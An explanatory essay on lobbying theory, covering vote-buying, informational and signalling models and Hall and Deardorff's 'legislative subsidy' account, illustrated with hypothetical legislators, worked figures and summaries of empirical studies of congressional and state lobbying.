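# Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy and Information Provision

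## What lobbyists do and whom they talk to

Lobbying is the attempt to influence a government decision by communicating with the officials who make it, usually on behalf of a company, an association or a cause. According to *Lobbying*, an encyclopedia entry by the political scientist Lester Milbrath, the word dates from about 1830, when representatives of American interest groups waited in the lobbies of Congress and the state legislatures to speak with members. The entry applies the term only when an intermediary between citizens and officials intends to influence a government decision. By this definition, a voter who writes to a senator on her own initiative is not lobbying, but someone her trade association pays to make the same case is.

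United States law defines lobbyists more narrowly. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is someone who works for a client for pay, makes more than one "lobbying contact" for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, includes planning, research and background work among those activities if the person doing the work intends it for use in a contact. A week spent on a cost estimate for a committee aide therefore counts toward the 20 percent, even if the conversation with the aide takes twenty minutes. The law covers contacts with congressional staff as well as with elected members.

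Lobbyists report every quarter on their clients, the issues they worked on, the money involved, and the chambers and agencies they approached. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, estimates in its annual audit, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), that 86 percent of reports listed the House of Representatives, 83 percent the Senate, and about half a federal agency. But lobbyists do not have to name the legislators they spoke to (Serlin and You, *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, 2025), so researchers have had to rely on surveys, interviews and indirect evidence to find out.

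Federal lobbying cost about $5.3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's analysis of disclosure filings. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, a research survey by de Figueiredo and Richter (2013), attributes over 84 percent of federal lobbying spending to corporations and trade associations, and 2 percent to membership groups built around an issue or ideology. Business makes up a smaller share of the groups that lobby than of the spending. In a sample of 98 issues before Congress between 1999 and 2001, business and professional groups and their coalitions made up 54 percent of the groups lobbying, and citizen groups, unions, foundations, think tanks and governments made up the rest. Only about a tenth of publicly traded companies lobby in their own name, and most small interests work through trade associations.

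Many lobbyists used to work in the offices they now visit. LegiStorm's *Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review* counted 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025, up more than 45 percent from the year before.

### A legislator's office and the stages of a bill

A US senator employs 30 people or more and a House member nearly 20, while members of other national legislatures might have one or two, according to Patterson's lecture on Congress and its constituencies, *Transcript*. Most of these staff write press releases, sort out constituents' problems and arrange speaking events rather than work on legislation.

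Members have few resources left for policy compared with the number of subjects they are supposed to care about. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) treat a member and staff as one "enterprise" that is always short of time, information and labour. *Effort* here means the time, staff work and knowledge an office puts into an issue. *Legislative capacity* means a legislature's own staff, time and expertise, excluding outside help.

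Representative Lind, a hypothetical House member, has staff with 100 hours a week left for legislation after they deal with the press and constituents, roughly the hours of two and a half full-time aides. They spend 40 hours on keeping rural hospitals open, a major issue in her district, and 30 on crop insurance. Another 10 go to a bill that would make AI companies report the results of their safety tests, which Lind supports but has never made a priority. The remaining 20 go to whatever else comes up. If Lind wants to do more on one issue, she has to do less on another or find extra hours from somewhere else.

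An *ally* is a legislator who already shares a group's aim on an issue. The same legislator can be a stronger ally on one issue than on another. Lind is a strong ally of the hospital association because she spends much of her effort on its cause, but a weak ally of a group campaigning for AI test reporting because she spends little effort on that. An *undecided legislator* has a weak or unknown position on the issue.

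Lind can affect a bill at several points, some of which require far more resources than others. The first is drafting, when somebody has to turn an aim into legal text that specifies which hospitals qualify, how much they receive and who checks. The bill then goes to the committee responsible for the subject, which may hold hearings on it, rewrite it or take no action on it. The committee's chair largely controls its agenda and has a more professional staff than an ordinary member. Members can propose amendments in committee and often again on the floor, and a single amended clause may matter more to a company than the rest of the bill. The floor vote comes last, if the majority party's leaders schedule one. Many issues lobbyists work on never reach a floor vote.

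Legislators also do informal work throughout the process, such as building coalitions, negotiating compromises, persuading colleagues and using procedure to block legislation. Hall and Deardorff observe that nearly everything on this list takes considerable effort, with the exception of voting. Lind can vote for the hospital bill in a few minutes, but her aides might need two weeks to prepare an amendment that survives committee.

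### The puzzle of lobbying friends

Around 1960, two large research projects studied what lobbyists in Washington were doing. Their findings differed from the popular picture of lobbying, which focuses on a last step that takes little effort, winning a wavering legislator's vote.

*American Business and Public Policy* (1963), by Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Anthony Dexter, examines the politics of foreign trade from the years of the Marshall Plan to the arrival of the European Common Market. It covers public opinion, the business community, the lobbies and Congress. Bauer, Pool and Dexter reported that lobbyists gave most of their attention to strong supporters, whose views least needed changing, and worked as "service bureaus" for them or as "adjuncts" to their staff. They thought the persuasive power of lobbyists on Capitol Hill was largely a myth.

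Working separately, Milbrath interviewed 101 of the 614 registered lobbyists who had Washington addresses in the first half of 1956, and partially interviewed another 13. He also conducted 38 interviews with members of Congress and their staff. The retrospective *Lester Milbrath's 'The Washington Lobbyists', Fifty Years On* quotes the line from his 1963 book that later scholars remember best: "Most lobbyists do not bother to communicate with those they know are opposed." Lobbyists found talking to opponents painful and thought it a waste of time. Milbrath explained that officials' existing views form a "perceptual screen" that blocks messages they do not wish to hear, so lobbyists do better to approach receptive officials. Like the trade researchers, he concluded that lobbying had rather little influence on policy, and that voters, fellow officials and an official's own philosophy usually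 counted for more.

Lobbying allies looks like wasted effort if the purpose is to win votes. The hospital association's lobbyist sees Lind's aides every week, though Lind would vote for the hospital bill without these visits, while an undecided member gets no visit. Inexperience is unlikely to explain this. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues, deal with the same people for years and are paid well for results, and many of them once worked for Congress and can tell a safe vote from a doubtful one. Hall and Deardorff remark that if rational-choice models explain anybody's behaviour, they ought to explain a lobbyist's.

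Part of the pattern has more ordinary explanations, such as access. Opponents refuse to meet with lobbyists, or meet with them and don't listen. This explains why lobbyists avoid opponents, but not why they would pass over undecided legislators.

Another explanation is ignorance. Theodore Lowi's review of the trade study, *American Business, Public Policy, Case-Studies, and Political Theory* (1964), reports that one lobby for freer trade kept a list of where members of Congress stood, and almost a third of the recorded positions were wrong. The lobby listed nearly 15 percent of members as "undecided", which in most cases meant that nobody had contacted them. A group that poorly informed might talk to its friends because they are the only people it can reliably identify. This could be part of the explanation for the 1950s, but it is less convincing for the present industry, which had more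 than 10,000 registered lobbyists by 2016, compared with roughly 1,000 when Milbrath wrote.

The early evidence also has a weakness: much of it is what lobbyists chose to tell interviewers. Because their trade is distrusted, lobbyists have a reason to describe themselves as helpful suppliers of information to willing listeners. Some later scholars thought lobbyists had misled Milbrath, and the retrospective cites two who complained of his "Boy Scout-like picture" of the profession. Even so, it reports that later surveys have generally supported his findings about what lobbyists do. His belief that lobbyists had little effect has held up less well.

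Later research still finds this pattern, but in a weaker form. De Figueiredo and Richter describe a growing consensus that groups lobby both their allies and legislators near the middle on either side of an issue, but not their staunch enemies. The puzzle remains because allies still get so much of the attention when, on the vote-winning account, they should get very little.

### Three answers, and how to tell them apart

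In one family of theories, lobbying changes legislators' positions. In *exchange theory*, groups trade money or other favours for votes or effort. In theories of *informational lobbying*, they change what a legislator believes about a policy or the voters back home. Under both, lobbying allied legislators has to be secondary, for instance a defence against opposing lobbyists who may be trying to win them over.

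In a second family of theories, lobbying helps allies do more of what they already want to do. Hall and Deardorff call this help a *legislative subsidy*. A lobbyist gives a legislator free policy analysis, political intelligence or labour to support work on a shared aim. Political intelligence means knowledge of the current political situation, such as a count of likely votes or a warning about a rival amendment. Hall and Deardorff accept the old description of lobbyists as service bureaus but draw the opposite conclusion, that the service function "is why lobbying is important, not why it is not".

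In the third family, a group informs a friendly legislator, who acts as an *intermediary* and passes the information on to less friendly colleagues. The group's aim is still to change those colleagues' minds. Serlin and You describe this as a more recent strand of informational theory.

Three kinds of observation help to separate these accounts: whom groups contact, what they hand over, and what changes afterwards.

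| Account | Main targets | What the lobbyist supplies | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying changes positions | Undecided legislators, weak allies and mild opponents | Money or favours, or evidence about a policy or about voters | The vote of the legislator contacted |
| Lobbying helps allies do more | Allies, above all strong ones | Analysis, political intelligence, draft text, staff labour | The ally's effort, with the vote as before |
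| Lobbying informs allies who persuade others | Allies whom undecided colleagues will listen to | Evidence that the ally can pass on | The votes of colleagues the lobbyist may never have met |

Contact records can count against the simplest vote-winning theories, but they cannot distinguish between the other two accounts, since both predict that lobbyists will contact allies. A rise in allies' effort doesn't settle the matter either, because in some versions of exchange theory groups pay allies for their time rather than their votes, which would also raise effort. Researchers then need to know whether the office received a campaign contribution or a draft amendment.

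Suppose a hospital lobbyist gives a legislator, Lind, a twelve-page memo on hospital closures that would have taken her aides ten hours to research. If the aides use it to write an amendment they wouldn't otherwise have had time for, the memo was a subsidy. If Lind passes the memo to a colleague who is undecided on a bill, and he then decides to support it, she was an intermediary. The lobbyist's visit looks the same in both cases, and one memo could easily serve both purposes.

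Votes are also easier to observe than effort. Congress publishes roll-call votes, but no public record shows how an office divided its hundred hours. Researchers have to infer effort from evidence such as bills introduced, amendments offered and speeches made. Studies that look only at votes could therefore find that lobbying does almost nothing, even when it changes much of what legislators spend their time on.

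## The view that lobbying changes legislators' positions

### Trading contributions for votes

Members of Congress need money for their campaigns, and many of the groups that lobby them also run a political action committee (PAC), which gives money to candidates. According to exchange theory, a contribution gives a legislator enough reason to vote in a way she otherwise wouldn't, even if her opinion of the policy stays the same.

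Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, gave the theory its best-known formal version, which concerns tariffs. Each industry's lobby offers the government a schedule of contributions, with more money for policies the industry prefers. The government then picks the policies that maximise *C* + *aW*, where *C* is total contributions, *W* is voters' welfare and *a* is the weight it puts on welfare relative to money. It therefore grants a tariff only if the tariff brings in more than *a* times what it costs the public. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, estimated *a* from American trade protection in 1983. The pattern across industries fitted the model, but *a* was between 50 and 88. Even at the low end, an industry would have to pay over $50 for each dollar of harm to the public. These estimates imply that contributions influenced trade policy, but only slightly.

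The model assumes that both sides keep their promises. No court will enforce the sale of a vote, so a legislator could take the money and vote as she pleases, or a group could promise money and never pay. Hall and Deardorff describe this as the central difficulty for exchange theory and review several attempts to solve it. James Snyder argued in 1992 that groups make long-term investments in politicians, and that both sides keep their promises because they want future deals. McCarty and Rothenberg doubted this in 1996 because short-term temptations can undermine a long alliance. In 1998, Thomas Stratmann proposed a shorter deal, in which the group pays something just before the vote and the rest after seeing how the legislator voted.

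Stratmann tested this on contributions from agricultural PACs. Farm groups gave shortly before key votes on farm bills and selectively afterwards, as his account predicts. But the extra money that bought a vote was only about $180 during debate on the 1985 bill and $130 on the 1990 bill. Hall and Deardorff comment that legislators were practically giving their votes away at such prices.

Defenders of exchange theory can reasonably answer this in two ways, but the answers make the theory consistent with almost any pattern of giving, including none. If Snyder is right, the price of a legislator's support is everything she expects to receive from the group over her career, and the money given around one vote is only part of it. A group might also get its way by threatening to fund a challenger, and so may never have to pay anything.

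PACs also give most to legislators who already agree with them, which raises the same puzzle as lobbying allies. In *Buying Time*, Hall and Wayman (1990) kept the idea of an exchange but changed what the group buys. They noted that research on contributions and floor votes had found little support for the charge that money dominates Congress, and proposed that groups pay sympathetic members for their time and activity, especially in committee. This explains why the money goes to allies, but in 2006 Hall and Deardorff thought the explanation was inadequate. The deal is still unenforceable, and the typical PAC contribution was well under $1,000. A legislator who is always short of time and receives thousands of contributions in an election cycle is unlikely to sell much time for that amount.

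Two other facts suggest that contributions are at most a small part of lobbying. Groups such as the Center for Science in the Public Interest regularly get access to congressional offices, though few organisations of this kind have a PAC or many members to mobilise. Interest groups also spend about six times as much on federal lobbying as on campaign contributions, according to *Endogenous Cost Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Cameron, 2019). If contributions were what persuaded legislators, groups would probably not spend so much more on lobbying.

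### Why a biased source can still inform

Informational lobbying has no enforcement problem, because a legislator who has changed her mind has no deal to break. John Mark Hansen argued in 1991 that information about voters is very important because legislators are often unsure which positions will get them re-elected, and groups can know more about constituents than legislators do. But a lobbyist also has a reason to mislead the legislator.

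How serious this problem is depends on how far apart the legislator's and lobbyist's aims are. Suppose Representative Dunn, a hypothetical colleague of Lind's, has to decide how much to spend on rural hospitals. The true need could be anything from zero to $100 million, each amount equally likely, and only the hospital association knows the figure. Dunn wants to spend exactly what is needed, while the association wants $10 million more than that. Its claims are *cheap talk*, messages that take no money or effort to send and that Dunn cannot check. If she believed exact figures, the association would add $10 million to each, so she can't believe them.

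Dunn can believe a vaguer message. If the association tells her only whether the need is "low", meaning under $30 million, or "high", she spends the middle of the range, which is $15 million for "low" and $65 million for "high". When the true need is exactly $30 million, the association would like her to spend $40 million, which is equally far from both amounts. It prefers $15 million when the need is lower and $65 million when the need is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

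If the gap between them widens to $20 million, the dividing line that keeps the association honest falls to $10 million, and "high" covers nine cases in ten. At $25 million the line reaches zero, so the association would say "high" whatever the truth, and Dunn learns nothing. This example follows a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The model poses a problem for the view that lobbying wins votes, because free advice is most believable between a group and its allies, whose votes the group already has.

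A group that wants to convince a less friendly politician therefore needs more than unsupported claims. It might have *verifiable information*, evidence that it can withhold but not fake, such as audited hospital accounts. The risk that the politician will investigate might also deter the group from lying, a case that the economist Eric Rasmusen modelled. In his model, lobbying benefits society most when investigating is expensive, because the politician then has the greatest need for information from others. The group can also spend money in a way that would make sense only if its claim were true.

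### When paying to lobby is credible

Jan Potters and Frans van Winden analyzed this last possibility in 1992. The numbers below are adapted from a game in their 2000 paper, *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment*.

Dunn now faces a yes-or-no vote on the hospital bill. She thinks there is a one-in-three chance that closures are a serious problem, and she will vote yes only if she comes to believe the chance is at least two in three. Without lobbying, she votes no. The association knows whether the problem is serious or mild and wants a yes vote either way. A yes vote is worth $600,000 to the association if the problem is serious and $200,000 if it is mild. What Dunn can infer from a lobbying campaign depends on its cost.

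| Cost of the campaign | When the association lobbies | What Dunn does |
|---|---|---|
| Under $200,000 | Always if closures are serious, and a quarter of the time if they are mild | Votes yes only some of the time after a campaign |
| $200,000 to $600,000 | Only if closures are serious | Votes yes after a campaign |
| Over $600,000 | Never | Votes no |

In the middle row, the campaign costs $300,000. The association would lose money on it if closures were mild, so Dunn can take the campaign as proof that they are serious.

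At $50,000 the association is tempted to bluff. If it lobbied every time, a campaign would tell Dunn nothing and she would ignore it. If it bluffs in a quarter of the mild cases, then two campaigns in three come from serious ones, which is exactly her threshold, since 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4) = 2/3. She is then indifferent, and votes yes a quarter of the time. That is just often enough to make a bluff break even, because a quarter of $200,000 is $50,000. A dearer campaign would convince her more often: at $150,000 she would vote yes three times in four. (If Dunn leaned towards the bill to begin with, the outcome would be harder to pin down. Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, showed that the original analysis had missed an equilibrium for that case, at intermediate costs.)

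Both sides would do better if the association never bluffed, but it can't commit to that. Once it has paid for a campaign, what it says makes no difference in this model, because the words are cheap talk and only the expense carries information.

Hall and Deardorff object that a legislator deciding how to vote already hears from party whips, colleagues, the White House and people in her district. They ask what a lobbyist could add, and why lobbyists would bother with long reports and detailed analyses. Someone who believes in costly signalling could answer that a long report persuades partly because it was expensive to produce, but that doesn't explain why staff would read it.

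Dunn must also be able to see the spending. Federal disclosure reports come out quarterly and may not appear until after the vote, so she would have to judge the spending from the studies, experts and staff that the association sends her.

Potters and van Winden had 142 students and 30 professionals, mostly public affairs and public relations officers, play a version of this game for money, with coloured discs in place of hospitals. Senders paid for a message 73 percent of the time when the facts favoured them and 46 percent when they didn't. The theory predicts 100 and 25 percent, so senders bluffed much more often than expected. Receivers still made the choice the sender wanted 39 percent of the time after a message, compared with 7 percent without one. Tripling the cost of a message raised its success rate from 27 to 52 percent.

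The professionals sent a message more often than the students did when the facts favored their side (87 against 70 percent). When the facts were against them, they sent one about as often as the students did, although their profession's codes of conduct forbid misinforming people. The experiment provides little evidence about how real legislators respond, because it included only three sessions of professionals, and professionals also played the receivers in those sessions.

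### A test on spending in the states

De Figueiredo and Cameron tested a version in which the group chooses how much to spend. The legislature wants a policy that matches the true state of the world, θ, and the group wants θ + δ, so δ measures how far apart they are. At the honest answer, pushing the legislature's estimate up by one unit is worth 2δ to the group. Exaggeration stops paying only if the spending needed to back up a claim rises at the same rate, which gives

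spending = 2δ(θ − θ_min),

where θ_min is the lowest possible value of θ. Doubling the distance between group and legislature doubles the spending, and a group in full agreement spends nothing.

The data cover more than 50,000 annual observations of lobbying spending by individual groups in twelve states. The main test uses a smaller set of 7,052 observations on 600 firms and unions that lobbied in more than one state. It treats firms as closer to Republicans and unions as closer to Democrats. With controls for group, state and year, spending was about 30 percent higher when the opposing party held both chambers and the governorship than when the friendly party did. An alternative estimate, based on changes over time, put the increase at 73 percent. The relationship also held when ideology scores for each group replaced the party labels.

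Differences in state budget calendars allowed a more demanding test. Some states write a budget every two years and can hardly change policy in between, so a group that wins in the budget year keeps its gain for twice as long. The model predicts that groups in these states will spend twice as much in budget years as groups in states with annual budgets. They spent an estimated 82 percent more, which is statistically indistinguishable from double. Nine of the model's ten predictions held, although two of the nine describe a drop in spending between budgets that had prompted the extended model. The prediction that failed was that groups would spend more in off-years in states where the legislature could still act easily than in states where it couldn't.

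This is good evidence that groups spend more when the government is against them, but weaker evidence that they spend the money on persuasion, because the records don't show whom the lobbyists approached. A group with few allies in power might spend more on helping each of them. Budget years also draw more attention to every issue, which de Figueiredo and Cameron acknowledge could account for part of the pattern. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*, note more generally that it is unclear what spending reveals about a group's strategy or its agreement with policymakers.

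### Lobbying allies to keep them

Persuasion theorists still had to explain why lobbyists visit legislators who already agree with them. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994) proposed in *Counteractive Lobbying* that a group lobbies its allies when it expects the other side to lobby them too. Suppose a weak ally of the hospital association has a 60 percent chance of voting for its bill, and a visit from an insurers' group would cut that to 45 percent. A visit from the association is worth making if it restores the 60 percent chance, even though an observer would see a lobbyist visiting an ally whose position never changed.

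The same reasoning gives the association little cause to visit Lind. If she is 98 percent certain to vote yes, the insurers won't visit her, so the association has nothing to counteract. Hall and Deardorff point out that in the formal model, lobbying by both sides peaks at evenly balanced legislators and falls towards either extreme. Groups should therefore lobby weak allies no more than weak opponents, and less than undecided legislators, while leaving their strongest allies alone. This is hard to reconcile with how much attention strong allies get.

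Austen-Smith and Wright (1996), in *Theory and evidence for counteractive lobbying*, defended their account in an exchange with Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech over whether data can test such models. Their defense came ten years before Hall and Deardorff's paper, so it doesn't answer the objection about strong allies. Counteractive lobbying remains a plausible reason to visit a wavering ally, but it is a much weaker explanation for weekly visits to a committed one.

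### Where changing positions makes sense

Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's position when three conditions all hold: the legislator's preference is weak, a public vote will probably settle the matter, and the result of that vote is in doubt. A close floor vote on the hospital bill would qualify, and the association would then have good reason to spend the week on Dunn. Hall and Deardorff think such occasions are fairly uncommon, since most members have firm positions on most issues and much of the important work happens in committee or in private.

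Campaigns that mobilise voters can also change what legislators want, sometimes without changing a vote. Hall and Deardorff imagine a lung charity that gets parents of asthmatic children worried about air pollution. A legislator near the middle might switch sides. One who already favours clean air would vote as before but work harder on the issue because more of her voters now care about it. A firm opponent might still vote no but do less to fight the bill.

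## The view that lobbying helps allies do more

Hall and Deardorff built their theory around the lobbying of strong allies, which exchange and persuasion theories have trouble explaining. Such an ally needs no persuading, but she is short of time, and a lobbyist's help can free some up.

### Five assumptions and three kinds of help

The theory makes five assumptions about Congress. First, a legislator has to work at a policy to have much influence on it. Second, her office is short of time, information and labour. Third, she cares about several policies at once. Fourth, she cares about some more than others, depending on her own commitments and her voters' interests. Finally, lobbyists are specialists. Lind follows dozens of subjects, while the hospital association's lobbyist may have spent fifteen years on hospital payments.

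A specialist lobbyist can supply an allied legislator with information and work that she would otherwise have to produce herself or do without. One example is policy analysis, condensed for a busy office. Hall and Deardorff quote a senator who told the political scientist Donald Matthews, for a 1960 book, that lobbyists could explain in half an hour what would take hours of reading. Lobbyists also supply political intelligence, such as advice on procedure or forecasts of how other members will react to a proposal. This is especially helpful to members who sponsor bills or lead a committee or party. Lobbyists also supply labour, such as writing speeches and working out the details of amendments.

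Hall and Deardorff leave information about voters off this list because they treat it as changing a legislator's preferences. If Lind learned that her constituents were furious about a hospital closure, for example, she might want to do more about hospitals.

Legislators can also get analysis from sources such as executive agencies, Congress's own support agencies and think tanks. Lobbyists differ partly because they cover almost every cause, so a legislator can usually find one who shares hers. They will also do specific tasks for her, argue her side, and tell her where a bill stands that week.

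### The legislator's budget

Economists describe a shopper by her budget, which limits what she can buy, and her preferences, which determine what she picks within that limit. Hall and Deardorff describe a legislator the same way, except that her budget is effort, which she uses to make progress on issues. Progress can mean moving a policy closer to what she wants, making such a change more likely, or delaying a change she dislikes. The combinations of progress that Lind can achieve with her 100 hours a week form her budget line, and her preferences determine which combination she chooses.

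Exchange and persuasion change a legislator's preferences, so she picks a different point on the same budget line. A subsidy moves the line outwards without changing her preferences.

The paper's appendix puts this into symbols. Let *A* be progress on the lobbyist's issue and *O* progress on all other issues. The legislator tries to make

*U* = [*O*^ρ + (*wA*)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

as large as possible. Here *w* is the weight attached to the lobbyist's issue, and ρ, which is always below 1, reflects how willing she is to accept progress on one issue in place of progress on another. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures the same willingness on a more convenient scale. A legislator with σ near zero wants to advance her issues in nearly fixed proportions. One with a high σ will readily neglect some issues when another becomes easier to advance.

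Her office has *E* hours. An hour spent on other issues yields one unit of progress, and an hour spent on the lobbyist's issue yields *r* units, so *r* measures how productive the office is on that issue. The lobbyist adds either a fixed number of hours, *g*, or *m* hours for every hour the office itself puts in. If the office puts in *e* hours of its own,

*A* = *r*(*e* + *g* + *me*).

The legislator's budget constraint is then

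*O* + *pA* ≤ *I*, with *p* = 1/[*r*(1 + *m*)] and *I* = *E* + *g*/(1 + *m*).

This is the same constraint that a shopper with income *I* faces at price *p*. A fixed amount of help acts like extra income, while help that grows with the office's own effort acts like a discount on one product, because each hour the office spends on the issue accomplishes more.

### Simple grants

A *simple grant* is a fixed amount of help. Hall and Deardorff give the example of material for a speech the legislator had already decided to make. Her staff save the time they would have spent writing it, and they need not spend that time on the lobbyist's issue.

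Suppose a memo on hospital closures saves Lind's aides ten hours. The model assumes that an office divides extra hours among issues in the same proportions as its existing hours. Lind gives hospitals 40 percent of her effort, so only four of the ten hours go to hospitals. The other six go to crop insurance, AI test reporting and the rest of her work.

In general, each free hour adds *A*₀/*I*₀ units of progress, which is the progress the legislator was making on the issue before the help arrived, divided by the hours she had (Equation A.9 in the appendix). When *r* = 1, this is the issue's share of her effort, *s*.

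Take two senators, Hale and Ortiz, who each have 200 staff hours a week for legislation. Hale gives rural hospitals 10 percent of her effort and Ortiz gives them 60 percent. The hospital association offers each of them 20 free hours. In Hale's office, total work on hospitals rises from 20 hours to 22, because she moves 18 of her own staff's hours to other issues. In Ortiz's office it rises from 120 hours to 132. The same gift adds 2 hours in one office and 12 in the other, so the association should help Ortiz first. (These figures, and those for matching grants below, are a calculation from the paper's equations. Hall and Deardorff give no numerical example.)

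The equations allow an office to withdraw more hours from an issue than it was spending, which is impossible. Lind spends only 10 of her 100 hours on the AI test-reporting bill. If a group gave her 20 hours that were useful only for that bill, she could withdraw at most 10 of her own, so total work on it would rise by at least 10 hours, not the 2 that the formula gives. If the same gift went to an office of the same size that already spent 40 hours on the bill, total work would rise by only 8 hours. A large gift can therefore increase total work on a bill more when it goes to a weak ally than to a stronger one, provided that the lobbyist's hours are of some use without the legislator's own.

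### Matching grants

A lobbyist's work often can't replace the legislator's own. A lobbyist can draft an amendment but cannot offer it, and he lacks the legislator's contacts and her standing with colleagues. Hall and Deardorff therefore think that most lobbying resembles a *matching grant*, in which the help grows with the effort the legislator puts in. They imagine a lobbyist who brings a member a good idea for an amendment. She likes it and tells her legislative assistant to drop what he is doing, work out the details with the lobbyist, write a speech and look for support. The office now spends more of its own time on the lobbyist's issue and has to put off some low-priority work.

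For a small matching grant, equation A.12 gives the extra progress per lobbyist hour as *A*₀/*I*₀ + *r*σ(*O*₀/*I*₀). When *r* = 1, this becomes *s* + σ(1 − *s*). The first term is the return on a simple grant, and the second is the added return from the discount.

| Extra hours of work on the issue per lobbyist hour | Hale (10 percent of effort) | Ortiz (60 percent of effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple grant | 0.10 | 0.60 |
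| Small matching grant, σ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Small matching grant, σ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small matching grant, σ = 2 | 1.90 | 1.40 |

A figure above 1 means the office adds its own time to the lobbyist's hour. With σ = 2, Hale adds 0.9 hours and Ortiz adds 0.4. A figure below 1 means the office moves some of its own time to other issues, so with σ = 0.5 those issues gain a little from the hospital association's help.

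When σ is above 1, the advice to help the strongest allies most can reverse. Hale spends 90 percent of her effort on other things, so she has much more time to redirect than Ortiz, and an hour of a lobbyist's help would produce more work on hospitals in her office. But if the association offers both senators one hour for every twenty of their own, it ends up supplying about one hour to Hale and six to Ortiz. With σ = 2, work on hospitals then rises by about 1.9 hours in Hale's office and 8.4 in Ortiz's, so the same matching rate still produces more in total from the strong ally.

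Hall and Deardorff's argument has a gap, because they derive the prediction that lobbyists favour their strongest allies from the equation for simple grants, yet consider matching grants more realistic. The prediction still holds if σ is below 1, or if lobbyists offer every ally roughly the same terms. Otherwise a group with very few staff might do better with sympathetic members who have so far done little. They note that lobbyists should prefer legislators with a high σ, but suspect that only a lobbyist who has worked closely with a member for a long time could estimate it. Nobody seems to know whether typical values are above or below 1, so it is hard to say how often the prediction would be reversed.

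### Does help on one issue spill over to others?

Whether real lobbying is more like a simple or a matching grant matters for a group's strategy and, as Hall and Deardorff point out, for constituents whose concerns compete for the same staff. A simple grant frees time for other issues, while a matching grant may draw time away from them, so the two should have different observable effects.

Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, treat lobbying as a simple grant and look for the spillovers in trade policy. One of their examples is the foundry industry, which makes metal castings. In 2016 American foundries had a higher tariff than two thirds of industries, although their firms had only 201 recorded lobbying connections with legislators between 2008 and 2016, against more than 10,000 for vehicle manufacturers. These records are indirect, linking a firm to a legislator when the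 firm's lobbyists gave money to the legislator's campaign. All but one of the legislators who won the American Foundry Society's award for supporting the industry came from districts with above-median employment in both foundries and the car industry, and the car industry lobbied the winners much more than it lobbied other members.

Car makers buy castings and presumably want them to be cheap. If they were paying these legislators to serve their interests, the legislators should oppose foundry tariffs. Serlin and You conclude that help from the car industry gave the legislators more capacity to protect another local employer. But members from manufacturing districts might support manufacturing in general, whoever lobbies them, so the foundry case illustrates this view better than it tests it.

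The paper's evidence from miscellaneous tariff bills is more direct. Such a bill suspends the tariff on a narrowly defined product, and until 2016 a firm that wanted one had to find a member of Congress to introduce it. Representative Ellen Tauscher of California, for example, introduced 16 in one Congress for chemicals used by a pesticide maker in her district, and two more for distributors of canned seafood. Serlin and You predicted the demand on each legislator using the industries in the district and the number of bills that other members were sponsoring for those industries. They did this to separate the effect of requests from the possibility that energetic legislators attract more of them. One extra predicted bill for an industry was associated with about 8 percent more bills for that industry and 4 to 7 percent more for all other industries. If the requests had used up the office's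 time, the second figure should have been negative.

These results favour the simple grant, but tariff bills are an easy case for it because an aide who has prepared one can prepare the next much faster, whichever industry asks. That skill would not help with a hospital bill. By contrast, the earlier study by Serlin and You, which covers the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade, found that legislators who received more lobbying on an issue were more effective on that issue and less effective on others, although the second finding depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Spillovers may be positive between similar tasks and negative between issues that compete for the same aides.

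### What the theory predicts

Hall and Deardorff list eleven predictions. In seven, they use a legislator's position on the issue to predict whether groups will lobby that legislator and what effect the lobbying will have.

| Legislator | How much groups lobby | Effect on the legislator's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ally | Most | Largest increase |
| Weak ally | Less | Smaller increase |
| Undecided legislator | Seldom | No increase |
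| Opponent | Not at all | No increase |

An undecided legislator is a poor target because the lobbyist can't tell whether she will use the help for his cause or waste it. Opponents are worse targets, since a lobbyist has no practical way to reduce the time a hostile office can spend on the issue. If an opponent received help by accident, he could use a private count of expected votes, but most of the help would be useless to him because the lobbyist prepared it to advance the other side's case.

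The model also predicts that, among equally committed allies, groups will prefer those whose offices have higher productivity, *r*, and that lobbying will increase those allies' participation. Committee chairs are usually among these more productive allies, as are majority party leaders, who can speed up, delay or kill a bill with little effort. When σ = 1, doubling *r* doubles the progress from each free hour.

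Productivity can also outweigh commitment. The return on a simple grant is *r* times *s*, so a committee chair with *r* = 4 who gives an issue 20 percent of her effort returns 0.8 units of progress per free hour, compared with 0.6 from an ordinary member with *r* = 1 who gives it 60 percent. This effect is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Groups that lobby a lukewarm chair more than a devoted backbencher may be following the subsidy model, or they may be trying to win over someone powerful. A researcher would have to measure productivity separately to distinguish these explanations.

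The remaining two predictions concern public interest groups. Legislators need help with their work in Washington, so they should welcome like-minded groups that have no campaign money and no members to mobilise, and lobbying by such groups should increase allies' effort. Hall and Deardorff draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Berry, who found that citizen groups regard research as their main advantage over other lobbies, largely because of their reputation for accuracy. Citizen groups' reports are also more likely to get favourable press coverage than material from corporations or trade associations.

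The theory also differs from the usual picture of lobbying in that lobbyists and legislators have no bargain to break. A lobbyist who shares a legislator's aim has every reason to give her his best advice. The theory therefore predicts that legislators will seek out lobbyists, as well as the reverse. Research by David Whiteman in the 1990s found that congressional offices often do call friendly lobbyists for help, and that some lobbyists feel pressure to provide it. The theory also predicts that opposing groups will rarely compete for the same legislator, because each side helps its own friends. Serlin and You found that both sides lobbied the same legislator in only 2 percent of roll-call votes.

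### Close votes, public campaigns and contributions

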